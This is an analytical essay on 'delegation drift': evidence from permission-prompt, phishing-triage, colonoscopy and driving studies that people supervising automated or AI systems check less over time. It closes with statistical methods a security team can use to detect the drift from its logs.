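### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In its August 2026 post on permission prompts, Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

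Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of all their prompts, so testers who had gone through 50 or more prompts refused a dangerous command only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts in general.

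Habituation would produce this pattern, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the study didn't measure anyone both early and late. For example, careful testers might catch 25% of dangerous commands and hurried ones 5%, however long they have been working. If 60% of the testers who see the command early are careful, the early rate is 17%. If only hurried testers click fast enough to reach 50 prompts, the late rate is 5%, even though nobody's attention has faded. Anthropic could have ruled this out by taking every tester through the same number of prompts and randomizing the position of the dangerous one, but the post doesn't say whether it did.

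The post also doesn't give the number of testers in the late group. If no part of the session had a rate above 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% means the late group had at most about 300 people. Chance couldn't explain a fall to 5% in a group of around 300, but in a group of only 20, a result that low would occur about one time in eight even if attention hadn't changed.

Most testers missed the command even early in the session. If every tester had done as well as the early group, about 179 would have caught it instead of 143. The decline over the session therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, and the other 874 need a different explanation.

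Perhaps many testers didn't recognise the danger. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous but doesn't print them, and it doesn't report asking a comparison group of testers directly whether a command was safe. Such a group would have helped to distinguish people who couldn't spot the problem from people who didn't look. Testers also had less reason to care than a developer working on her own project, since the worst outcome was damage to a test environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

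The company was making the case for its own product, so an independent repeat with published commands would be useful. Even if the decline is real, it occurred within a session. A developer who is down to 5% by late afternoon may be back at 17% the next morning. Delegation drift would also require the morning rate to fall from month to month, which this experiment didn't measure.

### People who stopped overruling a prediction

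In *The Dependency Dilemma* (2026), Bauer, Nofer and colleagues followed the same people through repeated rounds, so they avoided the problem of comparing different testers. They first described the experiment in a 2022 working paper, *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*. The 291 participants were recruited online in Great Britain, were 26 years old on average, and took about half an hour to complete the experiment.

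The task was an investment game. In each round, participants chose between a bond that always paid 2 units and a stock that paid either 4 or nothing. They earned two cents per unit and saw the correct answer after every choice. Four fictional experts each forecast whether the stock would pay. One was right 80% of the time when the economy was good but only 50% when it was bad, and the reverse was true of another. The economy stayed the same for five rounds, and participants learned which state it had been in only afterwards. With practice, they could work out which experts to believe and when.

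Participants played 12 games of five rounds each. In the first six games, 149 randomly chosen participants also saw predictions from a machine-learning model, which was right about 85% of the time. The researchers had told them how accurate it was. The other 142 never saw the predictions. After the sixth game, the predictions stopped without warning, and everyone played the last six games with only the experts.

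While participants had the aid, their chance of overruling any given prediction fell by 1.6 percentage points per game. For wrong predictions, it fell by 2 points per game, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Averages in the working paper imply that participants overruled about 25% of all predictions in the first game and 17% in the sixth, and about 31% and 21% of wrong predictions.

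These participants saw every mistake the aid made, unlike the analyst who never learns about the errors she misses. The feedback loop in which unchecked outputs count as correct therefore can't explain why they deferred to the aid more often. Bauer and colleagues point out that the participants also didn't get better at detecting when a prediction was wrong.

But participants weren't obviously wrong to give way. They would have chosen correctly about 85% of the time if they had always followed the aid, but they managed 71.7% because they overruled it too often. The reported averages imply that participants overruled about 21 of every 100 predictions, of which 17 had been right and only 4 wrong. They overruled 26% of wrong predictions and 20% of right ones, so their judgement about when to step in was only slightly better than chance. As they overruled the aid less, their share of correct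 choices rose from 68.7% in the first game to 73.9% in the sixth.

Over-reliance grew by the outcome standard, because people accepted more wrong predictions. By the strategy standard, they relied on the aid too little throughout, and their growing reliance moved them towards the better policy. A security team that counted only the errors its analysts let through would have reported a growing problem while the team's decisions were improving.

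### After the aid was gone

The cost appeared in the second half, when the aid group did worse than people who had never had it.

| Group | Correct choices, games 1–6 | Correct choices, games 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the aid (142 people) | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| Had the aid in games 1–6 (149 people) | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Aid group, if its first prediction was right (about 131) | 72.1% | 61.4% |
| Aid group, if its first prediction was wrong (about 18) | 69.2% | 65.4% |

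The gap of 3.2 points in the second half amounts to about one extra wrong choice for each person's 30 choices. The aid had given each person three or four extra right choices in the first half, so the aid group was still ahead over the whole experiment. The gap was widest just after the aid disappeared, at nearly 5 points, and shrank over the remaining games. The researchers report the difference as highly significant, but their test appears to treat each person's 30 choices as coming from 30 different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

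None of the participants had played the game before, so they had no skill in it to lose. Those who had the aid learned less about how to read the experts than those who didn't. For a security team, the result applies better to a new recruit who starts every investigation with the assistant than to a veteran. It still bears on error detection, because a recruit who never learns to judge an alert alone can't tell when the assistant has misjudged one.

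Experiments with generative AI support the same conclusion. Kuhn and colleagues describe randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which people did better with an AI assistant, then worse than the control group once they lost it. They also skipped problems about twice as often as the controls, although there was no penalty for wrong answers. How they had used the assistant seemed to matter. The 61% who mainly asked for solutions scored lower than they had on a test before the experiment, while the 27% who asked for hints and clarification scored higher. The two groups had similar scores on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in something that test didn't measure, such as how much they wanted to learn.

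One experiment lasted three months, but it measured learning rather than error detection. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes this study of students in chess clubs who trained with an AI tutor. All of them received tips at key moments, and some could also ask for help whenever they wanted, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Students who could ask for help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who received only the tips.

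In this controlled experiment, the students who could ask for help did so more and more as the months passed, even though they recognised that it spoiled their sense of achievement, according to passages that Glessmer (2026) quotes from the research paper. Unlike the analyst, they knew what was happening. When the researchers asked which kind of training students would like in future, 40% of this group chose no tips at all, making it their most popular choice. They also played 24% fewer training games than the other group, so some of the lost progress may have come from less practice.

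### What an early mistake does to trust

The last two rows of the table exist because the aid's first prediction happened to be wrong for about 18 people in the aid group. Its error rate afterwards was about the same for them (15.7%) as for the others (15.2%), yet they overruled 25.9% of its later predictions, compared with 20.4% for the others. Once they no longer had the aid, they did as well as people who had never had it.

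Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as a correction to people's calibration and suggest that software should let users see its occasional mistakes. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the group was tiny and the difference in later performance was only borderline (p < 0.08). The participants' trust also didn't move closer to the aid's actual reliability. The aid was still right 85% of the time, yet they overruled it more often, when they should have overruled it less. They seem to have gained practice at the task instead. A bad first impression made them think for themselves, so they did slightly worse while they had the aid and somewhat better once it was gone.

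These experiments don't establish whether such an impression wears off. Bauer and colleagues call the fall in blind reliance permanent, but they measured it over 29 further predictions and compared averages for the whole period. A gap that was large at first and had nearly closed by the sixth game could have produced the same average. The chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues was even shorter, ending after five conversations.

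Few laboratory studies run long enough to show whether people miss more errors the longer they work with an assistant. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed a large set of experiments on people working with AI and found that they typically ran for one session, with a median of 30 trials, and mostly didn't tell participants whether their decisions had been right. An analyst who reviews 200 alerts a month gets through 30 in about three working days. If the assistant makes a mistake, an experiment that short can't show whether her trust recovers after a few weeks of good summaries, or whether she then checks less than she did before the mistake.

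The few experiments that gave feedback tended to find that people and AI did better together than either did alone, which is some reason to think people can learn when to step in. But Bauer's participants had constant feedback and still did worse than the aid would have done by itself, so feedback evidently isn't enough on every task.

People may also stop learning about an assistant when they are busy. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* studied people whose only task was to classify ships with an automated aid. It raises the possibility that under a heavier workload people stop tracking how well the automation performs and fall back on what they already believe about it. If so, a busy analyst might rely on an opinion of her assistant that she formed when she had more time, and take a long time to notice that an update had made it worse.

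### Phishing analysts and the verdicts they questioned

The participants in the studies so far were testers, students and people recruited online. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 professional security analysts on tasks close to their ordinary work. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial evaluated Microsoft's own agent, which sorts the suspicious emails that employees report. Like Anthropic's experiment, the trial comes from a company with a product to promote.

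Each analyst judged 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdict on each email and the reasons for it, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order without being told that an AI had arranged them.

The agent had judged every email in the pool correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes. For a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365, for example, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and copied the explanation from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue included one phishing email that the agent appeared to call safe and one harmless email that it appeared to call malicious. The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. For comparison, it includes the group that couldn't see the agent's verdicts.

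| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Safe, and right | 86% | 65% |
| Safe, but wrong | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes that analysts weren't simply accepting the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious, and the figures seem to support this. They agreed with the verdict slightly more often than the control group, who couldn't see it, but that difference could easily be chance. They also spent about 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did.

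When a phishing email was wrongly labelled "safe", however, analysts who saw the verdict let the email through 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged it unaided. This result fills a gap in the study of the university SOC, where nobody knew whether any of the benign verdicts that analysts accepted were wrong. It also supports the practitioners' concern about missed attacks.

Bono assigned analysts to groups at random, so the control group shows roughly what the others would have decided without the agent, which ordinary work never records. Without the agent, 83% would have disagreed with a wrong "safe" verdict. With it, 54% did, so about a third of those who would have disagreed accepted the verdict instead. When the "safe" verdict was correct, 60% of those who would have disagreed accepted it (21 points out of 35). Analysts therefore followed the agent more readily when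 it was right, so their own reading of the email must still have affected their decisions. This calculation assumes that the verdict never led anyone to disagree who would otherwise have agreed.

Part of the difference may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent saw the planted phishing email between 6th and 25th, after all the flagged ones, while the control group could see it at any point. The analysts with the agent may have been more tired by then, or may have assumed they had already seen the dangerous emails.

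Drift can't explain the extra misses, because they appeared when analysts first used the agent. Each analyst worked through one queue, and Bono told those with the agent roughly how accurate it was beforehand (80% for "malicious" verdicts and 95% for "safe" ones), partly so that learning during the trial would matter less. A team that found its analysts accepting wrong "safe" verdicts after six months couldn't assume they had become careless, since they might have done the same on the first day.

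Bono concludes from the table that analysts add little by reviewing emails that the agent calls safe. Microsoft's product already closes those emails without showing them to anyone. Even on pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy, analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails found about three times as many malicious ones per minute as the control group. But in the same table, analysts caught 54% of the phishing emails that the agent had supposedly missed, and they will catch none of these if the software closes them automatically. Bono estimates that if the agent misses one malicious email in five, analysts who see only flagged emails identify 70% of the malicious ones, compared with 79% for analysts working alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

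Analysts who used the agent missed more phishing emails, but they also raised fewer false alarms. In each queue, 19 of the 20 emails with a "safe" verdict were actually safe. Analysts without the agent wrongly flagged about seven of those 19, and analysts with it flagged about three. Those with the agent avoided roughly 14 false alarms for every additional phishing email they let through. The trial gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email, so by its scoring this was a good trade. The extra misses would outweigh the benefit if a missed phishing email did more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for an email that steals an administrator's password, but less so for a clumsy scam that the recipient had already recognised and reported.

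## Does the same happen in clinical screening and assisted driving?

Researchers have also followed people doing other monitoring work, such as examining the bowel for early signs of cancer or driving a car that partly steers itself, over weeks or months of real use. Some drivers paid less attention to the road as they got used to the system, while others were distracted from the start. The evidence on doctors is disputed. One study reported that they found fewer growths when working without AI than they had before they started using it, but a later study found no clear change.

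### Nineteen experienced endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI detection software analyses the camera's video and marks anything that looks like a growth.

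Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' unassisted colonoscopies changed after they began using AI software in others. Their study appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, and Zhou (2025) reviews it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before and after the software was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

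The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later examinations, but they found them in 145. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size is very uncertain.

Other measures were less clear. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half. Doctors found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and eight afterward.

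### What else changed that winter?

This before-and-after study had no comparison group of clinics that went through the same months without the software, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

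The patients did change, but one known difference should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall harder to attribute to the patients. Women made up 62% of patients before the introduction of AI and 55% after it, and doctors find more adenomas in men. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% in the raw figures and by 31% after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

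But they could adjust only for what they had measured. Zhou points out that the study didn't report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. If the clinics were busier in the second period, doctors may have hurried and missed more growths for reasons unrelated to AI. Zhou also found it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to an examination without AI. There were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately, so the study can't show whether most of the 19 doctors got worse or only a few did.

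Even if the AI caused the fall, it may have changed the doctors' habits of attention rather than their skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over thousands of examinations. Zhou describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker may search the screen less actively on days without the software, even though she could still find the growths if she looked as she used to.

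### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025, before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across, rather than an adenoma. The rates in this table can therefore be compared within a row, but not between the two countries.

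| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, and concluded that they had observed neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

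The less experienced group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% comes mostly from a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, so they counted for less in the average. The other four doctors' rates rose from about 37% to 39%. Usage figures for coding agents can mislead in the same way when cautious users drop out.

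The experienced group is the better comparison with Poland, but its result is less reassuring than it looks. The margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also did no better with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much, which would make a loss of skill unlikely. The trial also could not have detected a decline confined to growths smaller than 5 mm.

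Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline could therefore occur during regular use and disappear afterwards, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. Neither study tested this explanation. To do so, researchers would have to measure the same doctors' unassisted work while they were still using AI in other examinations and again some months after they stopped.

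Two other studies offer evidence against a loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues, as summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may have improved for other reasons during the three-year study, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with the software did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

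A decline during regular use would also distort estimates of how much an assistant helps. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that gap might be due to doctors used to AI having become worse without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had used the software before. A security team could have the same problem if it compared assisted and unassisted work by the same analysts six months after introducing an assistant. The assistant would look more useful if the analysts had become worse at working alone.

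### Why lost skill makes drift harder to reverse

An analyst who can no longer investigate a stolen account can't tell whether the assistant's report on one is right. She can read the logs, and her activity record will show that she did, but she won't notice what is missing.

Lost skill can also make further delegation look sensible. If an analyst working alone used to get 90 alerts out of 100 right but now gets 80 for lack of practice, the case for deferring to an assistant that gets 95 right becomes stronger. This happens even though the assistant hasn't improved.

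The same thing happens to the rule that a check is worth making if it saves more time than it takes. Say the assistant is wrong about 2% of a certain kind of alert, and an uncaught error takes ten hours to repair. A check that always catches the error saves 12 minutes on average, so a five-minute check is worthwhile. If the reviewer's skill declines until she catches only 40% of errors, the same check saves less than five minutes, and the rule implies she should stop. If checking was also her main practice, her skill will then decline further. Each decision follows from the figures, but the team ends up with nobody who can supervise the assistant.

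The team may discover this only when it tries to take the work back. If an update makes the assistant unreliable and the manager tells everyone to investigate by hand, the analysts will still have the access and authority to do so, but they may work more slowly and less well than before the assistant arrived. In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, participants did worse than the control group once they stopped receiving predictions. Unless analysts have kept practising without the assistant, the team may no longer be able to carry out its written plan for returning to manual work.

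### Four weeks with a car that steers

Partial driving automation controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for four weeks and filmed them driving. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 drivers who used a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist.

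The researchers recorded how often drivers used their hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as using a phone or the car's controls, eating or grooming. They divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo's dealership updated the software twice during the project.

| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
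|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% of time | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted with it by the end. This looks like drift, and Reagan and colleagues think it appeared once drivers had used the system enough to trust it. In the second half, Group A also drove with both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5%, while Group B almost never did.

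However, these percentages come from very little driving. In weeks three and four, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on activities such as eating and grooming, so a few drivers could have produced most of the increase. Group A's rise in total distraction was not quite statistically significant, although its rise in hands-off driving was.

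Drivers also used Pilot Assist less as the trial went on. Total use across the three groups fell from 22 hours in the first half to 9.5 in the second. Over the same period, drivers in two of the groups paid less attention while the system was on. A security team that tracked only how often analysts used an assistant could miss a similar drop in attention.

Group C used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours, far more than the other groups, and from the beginning its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they used it. Their training had stressed the system's benefits, and researchers had recruited them by a different rule, so it's unclear why they behaved differently. Their distraction was high too early to be gradual drift. The same is true of the extra phishing emails that analysts missed when they first used Microsoft's agent.

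Whether the system also steers may matter as well. In an earlier trial, some drivers used a system that controlled only the car's speed. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that these drivers became much more likely to look at or pick up a phone as they got used to the system, but were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually.

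### Learning how long to ignore a reminder

Many cars remind drivers to pay attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examines how 14 people responded to these reminders during a month of driving a Tesla with Autopilot. None had used partial automation before.

At the time, Autopilot inferred that a driver was holding the wheel from small turning forces on it. If it detected none, it went through several steps:

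1. The screen flashed and showed a message to turn the wheel slightly.
2. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car sounded a tone, and then more tones.
3. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over the month, drivers triggered more first reminders but let fewer of them escalate. The estimated rate of reminders that stopped at the flashing message rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. A manager who tracked only escalated warnings would have concluded that drivers were becoming more careful.

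In the video, however, the share of time that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel around the first reminders rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Mueller and colleagues measured this over each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers responded to the reminder about as quickly as before, but took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner.

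Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the reminders and used the gaps for other things. This is a more active process than habituation, because the drivers still noticed the reminders and had worked out how little they required. Similarly, if a security team made analysts open one log before closing each alert, the analysts might learn to open a log without reading it, and the team's compliance figures would stay perfect.

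In about half of the cases where a reminder didn't escalate, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't applying enough force for the sensor to register it. Frequent false reminders give people a reason to treat the message as a chore. In about 3% of cases, the driver triggered the sensor with another part of the body, such as a knee.

The harsher penalty, losing access to Autopilot, may have worked better. Four drivers lost access a total of 16 times, but only once in the fourth week. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so this is weak evidence about drivers in general. The study also didn't measure attention between reminders or the effect on crashes. Some of the drivers' glances away may have been reasonable, on a straight road with little traffic.

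### A stationary car in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, in a mode that let the driver take both hands off the wheel. A car ahead changed lanes quickly to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda, killing its driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the car before the impact.

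The NTSB determined that the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and that over-reliance on the automation led to the distraction. The Honda's driver was impaired by alcohol, which may have contributed, and the Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stopped vehicle at night and at that speed. Situations like this, in which the automation most depends on the driver, are rare on ordinary trips.

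The Ford had a camera that monitored where the driver was looking, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. The driver kept looking away, glancing back only briefly. Like the Tesla's steering sensor, the system responded to a small sign of attention without measuring whether the driver had taken in what was ahead.

This case shows how over-reliance can lead to a death, but not how often it does. Investigators study crashes, and Reagan and colleagues note that the cars in fatal crashes aren't representative of all cars with these systems. They also say it is unclear whether people drive more safely with partial automation or without it.

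### How far the comparison goes

Drivers and security analysts both supervise a system that usually works, and they may go through hundreds of uneventful miles or alerts before they need to intervene. The driving trials therefore support the idea that attention can fall within weeks under such conditions. Endoscopists are a weaker match because they find an adenoma in roughly one examination in four and have to steer the camera themselves throughout.

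Colonoscopy is closer than driving to security work in how mistakes come to light. A laboratory can examine a growth that the doctor removed, but one she missed may remain unknown until the patient develops cancer. An analyst may also never hear about an attack that she and the assistant both missed. A driver who looks up and sees the car leaving its lane learns of the problem immediately. If drivers become less attentive even with such quick feedback, analysts might go on checking too little for much longer before anything corrects them.

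On the other hand, a driver has seconds to react and a moment's look at a phone can be fatal, while an analyst can usually reopen an alert later. Her attention also tends to go to other alerts, which may be a better use of it. Her work has no direct equivalent of hands-off time or glances off the road, and the percentages from the driving trials can't predict how many logs she will leave unopened.

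The systems also differ in scope. Polyp-detection software marks places on a screen, and the doctor can check whether each one is a growth. A security assistant handles many kinds of alert and explains its verdicts in writing. An analyst might therefore stay good at judging phishing emails but lose the ability to investigate stolen accounts, and a single test of her skill could miss this. Attackers also change their methods, so the skills an analyst has kept from before the assistant arrived may not be enough to check its work on a new kind of attack.

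## How can a security team detect the drift?

In the driving trials, cameras recorded where people looked. A security team can instead use the logs from its ticketing system, search tools and AI assistant, which already record much of what an analyst does before she closes an alert. If nobody examines those logs, the change is easy to miss. One SOC manager warned Thurner and colleagues that analysts might skip a review because it was easier, then skip another, until "the LLM makes more and more decisions, and we are not even noticing it". The manager didn't claim to have seen this happen.

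A security team can see from its logs that an analyst checks the assistant's work less than she used to. To find out whether that is a mistake, the team also needs alerts whose correct verdict it knows, because someone reinvestigated them or the team planted them.

### What should the team log?

The team needs separate figures for each person and each type of alert. Every signal also has an innocent explanation.

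| Signal | Possible sign of drift | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and override rates | She approves more and overrides less | The assistant has improved, or the alerts have become easier |
| Time spent on evidence | It falls | She reads faster with practice, or the summary now quotes the relevant log lines |
| Sources opened before the verdict | She opens fewer | She has learned which sources matter, or one screen now combines several |
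| Consecutive approvals | Her runs get longer | The assistant has made many correct proposals in a row |
| Standing permissions | They accumulate | The team deliberately automated a low-risk step |

Overrides are more informative if the team counts those that raise severity separately from those that lower it. At the university SOC, analysts who changed a verdict nearly always made it less serious, so the overall override rate was little evidence of whether they would question a "benign" verdict.

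The software should also store the time of each click, because a log that an analyst opens after recording her verdict wasn't part of the decision. Even then, the team can't be sure that she read a log she opened earlier, since she may have left it open while away from her desk.

Standing permissions can lower the approval rate even as reliance on the agent grows. Suppose an analyst approves 90 of an agent's 100 proposed actions, then grants a permission that covers 60 of the routine ones. The agent now asks about only 40, and she approves 30 of those. Her approval rate has dropped from 90% to 75%, although the agent does more without her. The team should therefore count the actions that ran under a standing permission as well as the ones she approved.

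Yu and colleagues propose streak audits, in which a second person inspects the work of any reviewer who has approved many changes in a row. They haven't tested the idea, and the threshold needs care. An analyst who approves a random 90% of proposals is more likely than not to approve at least 30 in a row at some point in 200, so a rule that flagged every run of 20 would flag nearly everyone with that approval rate. It makes more sense to look for errors in runs that are unusually long given the reviewer's usual approval rate.

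### How does a team turn logs into a warning?

The team starts with a separate baseline for each analyst, because careful analysts differ in how many logs they open. It might use the analyst's second and third months with the assistant, once she has learned how it works, and keep that baseline fixed. Comparing each month only with the one before would repeat NASA's mistake with the shuttle's O-rings, where damage accepted on one flight became the standard for the next.

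Next, the team has to allow for changes in the mix of alerts she reviews. Say she approves 95% of verdicts on phishing and 75% of verdicts on stolen accounts. In a month with 100 of each, her overall rate is 85%. If the mix shifts to 160 phishing alerts and 40 stolen accounts, her overall rate rises to 91%, even though she treats each type as before. The simplest correction is to calculate her rate for each type and combine the rates using the same mix every month.

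A team that pools data from several assistants or versions could mistake a change involving one of them for a general habit. In the habituation study by Yu and colleagues, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot's code, 3.8 for Devin's and 1.8 for Codex's, and neither of the smaller rises was clearly different from zero.

A trend model makes these adjustments together. A common choice is logistic regression:

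$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{analyst}} + b_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{version}} + d \times \text{months}$$

$p$ is the chance that the analyst approves a proposal. The first three terms account for how readily she approves in general, the type of alert and the assistant's version, so $d$ measures the monthly drift. If she starts by approving 80% of proposals, the odds of approval are 4 to 1. With $d = 0.1$, the odds grow by about 10.5% a month, and after six months she approves about 88%.

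If the vendor updates the assistant every month, the model can't easily separate drift from improvements in the assistant, since both increase over time. Having analysts who started at different times helps, because on any given day they use the same version but some have used the assistant for longer.

A trend model is best for looking back over several months. For a running check, manufacturers have long used the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small departures from a baseline until they amount to something. To watch for a fall, the team calculates

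$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\mu - x_t) - k)$$

where $x_t$ is this week's figure, $\mu$ is the baseline and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The team investigates when $S_t$ passes a threshold. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 summaries a week and used to open the logs for 90% of them. With an allowance of 2 points and a threshold of 20, six weeks might look like this:

| Week | Logs opened | Shortfall from 90% | Running total, $S_t$ |
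|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 86% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 84% | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 84% | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 82% | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 80% | 10 | 24 |

The chart raises an alarm in week six, although no week was more than two points below the one before. But a SOC that kept such a chart for each of five signals and 12 analysts would have 60 charts, and chance alone would probably set off several alarms a year. An alarm is a reason to review some of her alerts, but it would be unfair to treat it as a finding against her.

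Change-point detection looks for a sudden shift. The software splits the series at different dates and keeps a split only if separate levels for before and after fit the data much better than a single level. If every analyst's figures jump on the same day, a new version or a new policy is a more likely cause than all twelve analysts losing interest at the same time.

### What happened when researchers tried to detect habituation?

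In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, their September 2026 follow-up to the habituation study, Yu and colleagues used the same reviews to test whether software could detect the change in reviewers. They first checked whether the approval rate had risen gradually or jumped. It rose by about 1.6 percentage points with each tenth of a reviewer's experience. A straight line fitted better than a series of steps, by 12 points on BIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Statisticians usually consider a difference of that size strong evidence.

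A team that relied on change-point detection alone might therefore miss drift like this. But the line shows the average for the whole group, which would still have risen smoothly if each reviewer had abruptly stopped checking on a different date.

The researchers also expected people's comments to get worse as their attention faded, perhaps early enough to serve as a warning. They measured four properties of 10,104 comments:

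- how varied the vocabulary was
- how predictable the words were
- how often the comment named specific files, lines or pieces of code
- whether it asked a question or called for a change

None of the four declined steadily with experience, even among comments of 15 words or more. This may be partly because half the comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a measurable decline in vocabulary.

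They then trained a classifier to predict whether five consecutive comments came from the first half of a reviewer's comments or the second, "late" half. It scored 0.485 on F1, which combines the share of late sets it found with the share of its "late" guesses that were correct. Always guessing "late" would have scored 0.71.

A different classifier did slightly better, scoring 0.74. The researchers used a language model to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far a reviewer's recent comments had moved from the earliest ones. The classifier correctly flagged 88% of the late sets, but it also flagged about 62% of the early ones.

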